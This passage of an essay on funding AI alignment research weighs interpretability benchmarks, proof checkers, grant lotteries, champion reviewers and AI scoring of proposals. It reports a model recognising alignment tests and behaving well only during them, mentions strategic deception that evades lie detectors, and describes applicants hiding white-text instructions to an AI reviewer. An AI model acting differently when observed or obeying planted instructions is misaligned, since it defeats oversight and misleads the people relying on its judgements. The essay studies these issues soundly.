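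Researchers who still want full understanding propose different measures. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI suggests replacing a model's internal activity with the activity that researchers' explanations predict. If the explanations are right, the model should work as well as before. Another test is to disable everything outside the circuit that supposedly produces a behaviour and see whether the behaviour persists.

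Gao accepts that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He reports good progress on those. In 2022 the explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not exact, because his team used new models built to be easy to understand.

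One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because no one could hold all the details of a large model in mind. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers this kind of pessimism by pointing to biologists, who are not discouraged even though nobody designed the systems they study. Their example is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show that researchers will succeed before they need the result.

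### Would success carry over to stronger models?

Theorists can object that the models in all these tests are too weak. The earlier carry-over example showed how much a funding choice can depend on whether this is true. Gao, who works in interpretability, shares the worry and compares alignment methods that work for unknown reasons to a program someone fixed by changing settings until it worked.

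A test can stop working as models improve. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers subtracted the pattern of internal activity that went with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This was a success for pragmatic interpretability, as Google DeepMind's team says, but it also supports the theorists, because the model's improvement had made the tests misleading and the repair was only partial.

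The pragmatists reply that the first truly dangerous systems will probably look fairly similar to today's, and that anyone who doubts this should be less enthusiastic about nearly all experimental safety research. Theorists could agree with the second claim. According to Arb Research, people who rely on repeatedly adjusting current models tend to assume, among other things, that AI develops smoothly and that alignment is easier than building the relevant capabilities. Benchmark scores cannot confirm either assumption.

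Existing benchmarks provide some evidence about whether results carry over. In *AuditBench*, tools that helped with the easier models often made the agent worse on the harder ones, even though all the models came from the same original model. Zhong and colleagues sensibly conclude that success on an easy test guarantees little, while failure under favourable conditions is a bad sign. A common test is therefore better for ruling approaches out than for picking a winner. Even then, a funder should allow for the possibility that an approach failed because the test model was damaged or because the approach is still young. One supporter of Gao's position counts an approach as promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort.

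A track record would add a little evidence if teams finalised their methods on this year's models and the organisers applied them unchanged to next year's. But if methods fail only once a model can outwit its examiners, tests on earlier generations would not have revealed the problem.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Theoretical claims can cover models nobody has built. AI systems can now prove research-level theorems and write the proofs in a formal language, so a program called a proof checker can verify every step. This gives rival approaches an almost ideal neutral test of correctness. It also saves time for the few people who can follow a difficult alignment argument, since they no longer have to search it for mistakes.

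A proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Suppose a theorem states that a training method keeps the chance of unsafe behaviour below one in a million if the model meets the same mix of situations in use as in training. A correct proof would not reassure someone who worries about situations unlike those in training. The theorem also has to define "unsafe" as a formula, which may leave out the danger that matters.

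*Pando* contains a small example of what theory can add. Let Y be a model's decision on a new case, and let W be the output of an interpretability tool. The auditor already has the new case X, some earlier decisions D and the model's explanation V. Zhong and colleagues prove that the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here, I is the amount of information W carries about Y beyond what the auditor already has. For a tool to add 5 percentage points, I must be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. This holds for any tool and any model, however capable. But the theorem does not give the value of I for a particular tool and a real model, so researchers have to estimate it by experiment.

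As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the number of theorems a group produces will become a worse measure of its progress. A funder should look instead at the theorems' assumptions. It could ask a theory group to list them and pay other camps to search for real models that violate them. Theory groups could then join a common test without having to compete at building monitors. An assumption that survived this search might still fail for a future model, but the camps would at least be arguing about a specific claim.

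### What happens when money follows the score

Once funding depends on a test, teams have a reason to raise their scores whether or not their methods improve. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model explicitly thinks that it should lie. The detector would score very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss strategic deception.

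Researchers often judged sparse autoencoders by how easy their features were to explain on average. Smith and colleagues describe a useless design that would score very well on this measure. Of its 100,000 features, 96,000 are easy to explain because each responds to one particular pair of words. The other 4,000 make no sense to anyone, but they alone reconstruct the autoencoder's input. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often, which removes this particular loophole.

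As more teams compete, luck inflates the top score more. Suppose 20 tools that add nothing are given the same test, and chance shifts each score by about 2 percentage points (one standard deviation). If the errors are independent, the best tool will appear to add nearly 4 points on average, about as much as the real gains in *Pando*. Retesting that tool on fresh models would show that its gain was due to chance.

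A score can also change what people choose to study. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that researchers should ask separately whether they have learned something about a model and whether they have improved a safety measure. It predicts that once funders reward improvements in the measure, researchers will stop asking what they have learned. It also objects that interpretability researchers have to do the work of studying a model's internals while competing with people who don't. This objection is unconvincing as a complaint about competition, since a funder that wants a good monitor should buy the cheapest one that works, but it is a fair argument for a separate budget for understanding. Gao notes that strict measures have their own incentive problem, because researchers don't want to publish a result that is more rigorous but looks no more impressive than the last one.

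Hidden tests reduce some of this. Zhong and colleagues let an AI research agent spend about 25 hours and $600 trying to beat the existing tools on the car-buying models. Its best method beat relevance patching by 2.0 percentage points on those models, 1.4 on decisions the agent had not practised on, and 0.8 on models that gave false explanations. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a method fitted partly to the test would also be expected to gain less on unfamiliar material. A funder should count only scores on material that competitors have never seen.

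The material also has to change, because nobody can make a published flaw secret again. This is cheap for natural behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that investigating one costs $1 to $2, so a thousand would cost at most about $2,000. Organisers could also vary how they plant flaws, so that teams can't specialise in the traces left by one kind of training. Scores from different years would then be hard to compare, unless the organisers kept some old questions secret and reused them. They would also need someone outside the competition to guard the answers, which is hard to arrange in such a small field.

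Keeping the test secret does not help if it measures the wrong thing. To reduce that risk, each camp could write part of the test, including tasks it expects the others to fail. The organisers could report the parts separately, because a single total would require them to decide how much weight each part gets.

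## Can lotteries, champions or AI models replace a neutral panel?

A common test compares methods that already exist, but funders mostly choose among proposals for work not yet done. A funder that can't find a neutral panel could decide partly by lottery, which favours no camp. It could let one reviewer champion a proposal and fund it even if the other reviewers reject it. Or it could use an AI model, which can read every proposal and isn't an applicant.

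### How much do funding lotteries leave to chance?

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the proposals they consider too weak, and a draw decides among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 each for unusual health research. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Three panel members read each six-page application without knowing who wrote it and vote on whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable. Applications with at least two yes votes get a random number, and the council funds the lowest numbers until the money runs out. The panel still did most of the choosing, since it rejected 308 of the 394 applications between 2013 and 2019 and the draw eliminated only 30 more.

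The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, leaves more to chance. In 2022 it introduced a draw for research grants of up to £10,000. About 60% of applicants pass the quality threshold, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round it made 244 awards, a success rate of 19%, so roughly one in three of those who passed would have won.

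The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses a draw only for close calls. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, 2021) describes a statistical model that estimates each proposal's rank and the uncertainty around it. A proposal enters the draw only if its range of plausible ranks crosses the funding line. The SNSF's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024) found that 6% of proposals entered the draw on average. Some panel members thought the share was 25 to 33%, perhaps because it varied so much between panels.

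Germany's Volkswagen Foundation combined a jury with a lottery in Experiment!, a programme for risky ideas in science and engineering. Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance* describes the first such round, in 2017. Staff shortlisted 119 of 594 applications, and the jury rejected 34 of those and chose 17 to fund. The foundation then drew 17 at random from all 85 fundable applications, including the jury's choices. The jury had already chosen five of the 17 drawn, so the foundation made 29 grants.

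| Scheme | Applications that entered the draw | Chance of winning the draw |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2013–2019 | 22% | 65% |
| Volkswagen, 2017 | 14% | 20% |
| British small grants | about 60% | about 32% |
| Swiss schemes, 2022–2024 | 6% on average | – |

### What did the lotteries change?

After the British Academy introduced a draw, applications rose from around 600 a round to over 1,100. The share from researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of awards was two points below their share of applications both before and after, so the gain seems to have come from who applied and not from the draw itself. The Academy had no comparison group, so something other than the draw may have attracted the new applicants.

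At the Volkswagen Foundation, the change was mostly in who won grants. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* reports that women received one in six grants before 2017 and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) adds that the mix of applicants stayed largely the same.

The lotteries saved applicants less work than their supporters had hoped. In New Zealand, 75% of the applicants who answered Liu and colleagues' survey said the draw made no difference to the time they spent, typically about ten days. They still had to convince a panel before entering the draw. Larger savings are possible if the draw comes before the review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied Freiraum, a German programme for new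 ideas in higher education. In 2024 its applicants submitted outlines of at most 1,500 characters, and a draw chose 500 of the 5,792 eligible ones. Only those 500 could go on to submit full proposals for review, and 152 won. The team estimates that writing and judging the applications cost €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. The larger figure depends on people's guesses about what they would have done.

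But the Freiraum draw also discarded 91% of the eligible outlines before any reviewer judged them. That may be acceptable when thousands of people could do useful work. If only five teams could do a particular kind of alignment theory, a draw like this would probably eliminate all or most of them.

There is much less evidence about results. At the Volkswagen Foundation, 60% of the projects picked by the jury and 60% of those picked by the draw led to publications. Patents and later careers were also similar. This suggests the draw did no obvious harm, but the programme was looking for rare breakthroughs, and a publication rate would not show whether the jury was better at spotting them.

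*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used a New Zealand funding lottery as a randomised trial, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published about 5% fewer papers than losers and received 6% more citations, but the plausible range for papers ran from 33% fewer to 39% more. In a note from HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, team member Philip Clarke called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept.

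The trial measured the effect of funding, not whether the draw selected good proposals. Funders rarely learn that effect, because winners usually differ from losers in ways that also affect their later work. An alignment funder could hold a draw among its borderline proposals just to measure the effect of its grants, provided it agreed with each camp beforehand on what to measure and kept in touch with the losers.

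### Is a draw ever the best choice?

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a funder with a complete probability model of its reviews never needs a lottery to do as well as possible. A lottery picks one of several possible lists of winners, so its expected value is an average of the lists' expected values. That average can't be higher than the expected value of the best list, so the funder could do at least as well by choosing that list.

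The paper also describes faults in the Swiss rule. One is that a bigger budget can reduce a proposal's chance of funding. Suppose one proposal has an estimated score of 9 and a plausible range from 7.9 to 9.5, while nine others have scores of 8 and ranges from 7.5 to 8.5. With money for one grant, the funding line is at 9. Only the first proposal's range reaches it, so that proposal is certain to win. With money for two grants, the line falls to 8, all ten ranges cross it, and the best proposal's chance drops to 20%.

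The theorem is less of a problem for an alignment funder than for one whose reviewers share a standard, because it assumes a single probability model and the alignment camps disagree about which model to use. It also counts only the value of the proposals a draw selects, not the reviewing time saved or anything the funder learns by comparing winners with losers. The fault in the Swiss rule is more serious in practice, but a funder can avoid it by finalizing the list of proposals in the draw before it knows the budget.

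### Who sets the threshold?

A lottery still needs somebody to decide which proposals may enter, because "the lot is blind to quality", as the Volkswagen Foundation's *8 theses for a lot element in research funding* puts it. This brings back much of the problem of finding a neutral judge. Alignment camps can't rely on having roughly the same definition of "viable", which medical researchers can share even when they disagree about whether an idea is promising.

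If every camp has to approve a proposal before it enters the lottery, the lottery will contain only work that nobody strongly dislikes. It would exclude Proof, the theory proposal that oversight researchers scored 2 out of 10.

A funder could instead let any proposal into the lottery if the proposal's own camp approves it. Suppose three camps each have 30 proposals, and the funder can pay for 15. If each camp approves its best ten, each can expect five grants. But if the theorists approve all 30 of theirs, they hold 30 of the 50 tickets and can expect nine grants, while the other camps can expect three each. The other camps then have a reason to approve everything too, and if they do, the threshold no longer excludes any proposals. This can happen without cheating, because some camps may be more generous about what they call promising.

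If each camp has its own lottery with a protected budget, a camp can't get more money by setting a low threshold. If the theorists approve weak proposals, they only reduce the chances of their own strong ones. The funder still has to decide how much money each camp gets, as it does under any rule with separate shares.

A lottery also needs a rule against splitting one project into several applications to improve its chances. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) allow researchers to lead only one application per round. A draw works best when grants are small and similar in size. It would make little sense to enter Resolution's $160 million request in the same draw as proposals for a few months of one person's time.

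Even a draw with an agreed threshold may not be binding. Under the 2026 guidelines, the New Zealand council makes the final decision after considering government priorities and the balance of its other investments. A funder that can overrule the draw needs to state in advance what would justify doing so, or it could keep whichever results it likes.

### Letting one reviewer overrule the rest

A champion rule relies more on individual judgement. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes the basic version, in which a reviewer can, once per call, directly fund a proposal that seems exceptional but that others may overlook. One of the 17 applications the Volkswagen jury chose in 2017 won this way, against the votes of the other jurors.

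Denmark's Villum Foundation has a similar rule in Villum Experiment, its programme for unorthodox research. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three members of a 21-person panel independently rate each anonymous proposal. Each reviewer may cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one, as long as the applicant's CV passes a final check. A 2022 review form requires a written reason for the vote. Luebber and colleagues report that Villum now follows an approach very similar to Freiraum's. Where a draw comes first, a champion can save only proposals that got through it.

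A decisive vote would let a theorist rescue Proof without persuading any oversight researcher. But the votes have to be scarce, because if twelve reviewers have one each and there is money for ten grants, champions could spend the whole budget and make the panel's scores irrelevant. How many votes each camp holds also depends on how many of its members the funder invites.

Regranting goes further: the funder gives an individual a budget to spend on other people's projects, usually within limits and with a final check by staff. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for this. A regrantor can act quickly and may know promising researchers the funder's staff have never met. But those researchers may also be the regrantor's friends, former students or future employers.

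To see how much favouritism a funder could tolerate, suppose a panel's typical choice is worth 5. A champion's honest choice has a 20% chance of being worth 40 and is otherwise worthless, so it averages 8. A grant made as a favour is worth 1. Champions then do better than the panel as long as fewer than about 43% of their grants are favours. If an honest choice averages only 5.5, the limit drops to about 11%. So the case for champions depends on how much better they are than a panel at finding unusual projects.

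### What happened when programme directors ignored the scores?

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) provides the best evidence on individual discretion. It studies ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research. The agency's programme directors are technical experts on three-year terms. They get outside reviews of every full proposal but don't have to follow them, and the agency's head nearly always accepts their choices. A director with a conflict of interest hands the proposal to a colleague.

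Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would have been rejected if the agency had funded only the proposals with the highest average scores on each list.

The directors seemed to prefer proposals with a champion among the reviewers. When two proposals had the same average score, the one that divided reviewers was more likely to be funded. Each extra point on a proposal's highest score, on a five-point scale, raised its chance of funding by about 16 percentage points, while its lowest score made almost no difference. Directors were also more likely to fund proposals that reviewers called "creative", even after Goldstein and Kearney took the scores into account.

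The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others:

| Result by early 2016 | All finished projects | Difference for projects with low average scores |
|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 5.5 points lower |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points higher |
| Commercial progress, such as private investment | 32% | 3.1 points higher |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the estimates are very uncertain. For patent applications, the data are consistent with anything from about 20 points lower to 25 points higher. Projects whose lowest score would have ruled them out were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, so their harshest critics may sometimes have been right.

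Goldstein and Kearney could not observe what the rejected proposals would have achieved. The directors may have spotted good projects that reviewers missed, or the scores may have been so uninformative that ignoring them did no harm. Six years is also too short to judge technology that might take decades to matter. Kearney is also an investor with a firm that supports some of the companies ARPA-E funded.

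Even so, this is better evidence for a funder like Coefficient Giving than the NIH's rare exceptions, because ARPA-E's directors went against the scores about half the time. But ARPA-E's programmes start with a target everyone can check. One was for electric car batteries at $250 per kilowatt-hour or less, when they typically cost $800 to $1,200. A director could back an odd design and later see how close it came to the target. A grantmaker who backs an odd alignment theory has no such number, so others would find it harder to tell a bold choice from a favour.

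A funder could require champions to declare their connections and write down what they expect before the money goes out. It should judge each champion on many grants together, because even a good one will often be wrong. A champion whose choices succeed 20% of the time has a 33% chance of picking five failures in a row.

### How closely do AI scores match reviewers' scores?

AI models could at least relieve the shortage of reviewers, since they can read every proposal several times. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. Confidentiality rules required the models to run offline, and all were small by current standards. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, with its score for each application averaged over ten differently worded prompts.

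The table shows the average rank correlation with one reviewer or panel member, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship:

| Source of the other score | One reviewer | One panel member |
|---|---|---|
| Another person in the same role | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The model was a little worse than a reviewer at matching another reviewer, and much worse than a panel member at matching another panel member. But panel members had seen the reviewers' scores before giving their own, which probably made them agree more with each other. Given two applications, the model would pick the one with the higher average reviewer score 57 to 61% of the time.

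These numbers look poor partly because the reviewers disagreed so much. If reviewers' errors are independent, the average score from a very large group of them would have a correlation of only √0.24, or about 0.49, with a single reviewer's score. No model could match individual reviewers much better than that unless it learned to copy their particular mistakes. The model also saw only two sections of each application, and far stronger models now exist, so the study shows roughly the least that AI can do.

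It remains unclear what the models respond to. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) used 142 Swedish medical applications from 1994. Scores from the same Gemma model had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores when it was given only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it was given the full text. The sample is too small to show that the full text made the model's scores worse, but the result is a reason to check whether the scores depend on the research plan or just on how fashionable the topic is.

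Agreement with reviewers also doesn't show that a model can predict which research will succeed. Thelwall and colleagues mention a 2022 analysis of projects at Fermilab, a physics laboratory, in which older machine-learning methods predicted several measures of a project's outcome well, but the analysis didn't compare those methods with experts. Thelwall and colleagues also cite evidence that models' quality scores for research papers correlate positively with experts' scores, and that models can give useful suggestions to people reviewing conference papers. Helping a reviewer is easier than replacing one, because the reviewer can ignore bad advice.

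The Spanish foundation la Caixa already uses AI to screen applications in a way that limits the damage from mistakes. Language models score the proposals, and two experts quickly review the ones with the lowest scores. The foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also consider it weak. All the others get three detailed expert reviews. An alignment funder could copy this, provided at least one of the two quick reviewers came from the proposal's own camp. Otherwise two oversight researchers could reject a low-scoring theory proposal before any theorist had read it.

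*SAGE* (2026) breaks the review into 228 small questions and links each judgement to evidence in the application. It argues that people need to be able to inspect and correct the model's work, because a plausible score can still rest on an arithmetic mistake or on evidence for the wrong criterion. This structure makes errors easier to find, but someone still has to write the 228 questions, and each camp would write different ones.

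### What applicants would do about it

Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants may start writing for the AI instead of for experts. If the funder uses a model that anyone can download, an applicant can score a draft, revise it and repeat until the score stops rising. An applicant could also hide instructions to the model, for example in white text on a white page. Funders can defend against hidden text by extracting all the text from the file and having someone read it. Repeated revision to raise the score is harder to prevent because it looks the same as careful writing.

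Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, argue that as AI makes polished prose less informative, human panels may rely more on early results and track records, which partly reflect who received money before. They cite a Dutch study of early-career researchers with almost identical review scores. Those who narrowly won funding received more than twice as much later funding over eight years as those who narrowly missed it.

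### Is an AI model neutral?

The companies that train the strongest AI models have a stake in alignment research, even though the models themselves have no salary to protect. These companies employ researchers who favour particular approaches, especially oversight, and their products may depend on how well those approaches work. A model could pick up its developer's preferences from training without anyone intending it. It also has a conflict of interest when a funder asks it to judge proposals for controlling models like itself. Using a commercial model could also mean sending unpublished ideas to a company that works on rival ones.

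Models' training data is also uneven. A camp of 500 people writes far more than a camp of 20, so the data will contain many more descriptions of good oversight research than of good theory. A model might score a monitoring proposal highly because the proposal resembles so much other work, and rate an unfamiliar proof as risky. Human reviewers have this weakness too, but their gaps vary from person to person.

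Running a model many times doesn't remove such a bias. Suppose each score contains a shared error with standard deviation b, the same in every run, and a random error with standard deviation s. The typical error of the average of n runs is

√(b² + s²/n)

If b and s are both 1, a single run has a typical error of 1.41, and the average of ten runs has a typical error of 1.05. Averaging a thousand runs would still leave an error of about 1. If ten people each had a typical error of 1.41 but their errors were independent, their average would have a typical error of only 0.45. In Thelwall and colleagues' study, going from five prompts to ten raised the correlation with reviewers' average scores only from 0.24 to 0.26. Using models from several companies should help more, but probably less than using independent people, since the models learn from much of the same text.

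Thelwall and colleagues suggest that funders might be able to use a model in place of a draw. A model that agrees with reviewers 57 to 61% of the time seems better than a coin flip, but a coin flip's mistakes fall evenly on all camps. If the model's mistakes fall mostly on theory proposals, it could pick better proposals within each camp and still divide the money badly between camps.

### How a funder could check

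Models already helped to organise the competing claims in Mellers and colleagues' adversarial collaboration, and describing a camp's position is easier to check than ranking its proposals. A funder could start there:

1. Choose about 20 past proposals from each camp.
2. Ask the model to write the best case for each proposal, as its own camp would put it.
3. Ask members of that camp to write similar summaries of the same proposals.
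4. Mix the two sets, and have other members of the camp rate them without knowing which came from the model.

If theorists rate the model's summaries of theory much lower than summaries written by people, while oversight researchers can't tell the model's summaries of their own proposals from human ones, the model interprets theory less accurately than oversight work. The funder should not use it to compare the two.

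A model could pass this test and still be biased, since someone can describe a view fairly and still dislike it, so the funder also needs to test the model's scores. It could plant a serious error in a copy of each proposal and see how often the score falls. If the score falls for 18 of 20 monitoring plans but only 9 of 20 proofs, the model's high scores for proofs are weak evidence of quality. The funder could also rewrite a proposal in another camp's vocabulary without changing the plan. Any consistent change in the score would come from the wording.

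The camps should help design these tests and agree on the passing marks before anyone sees the results. The funder would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed models. A model that passed for oversight but failed for theory could still help compare monitors. Theorists would still have to read the proofs, perhaps with a proof checker to verify the steps.
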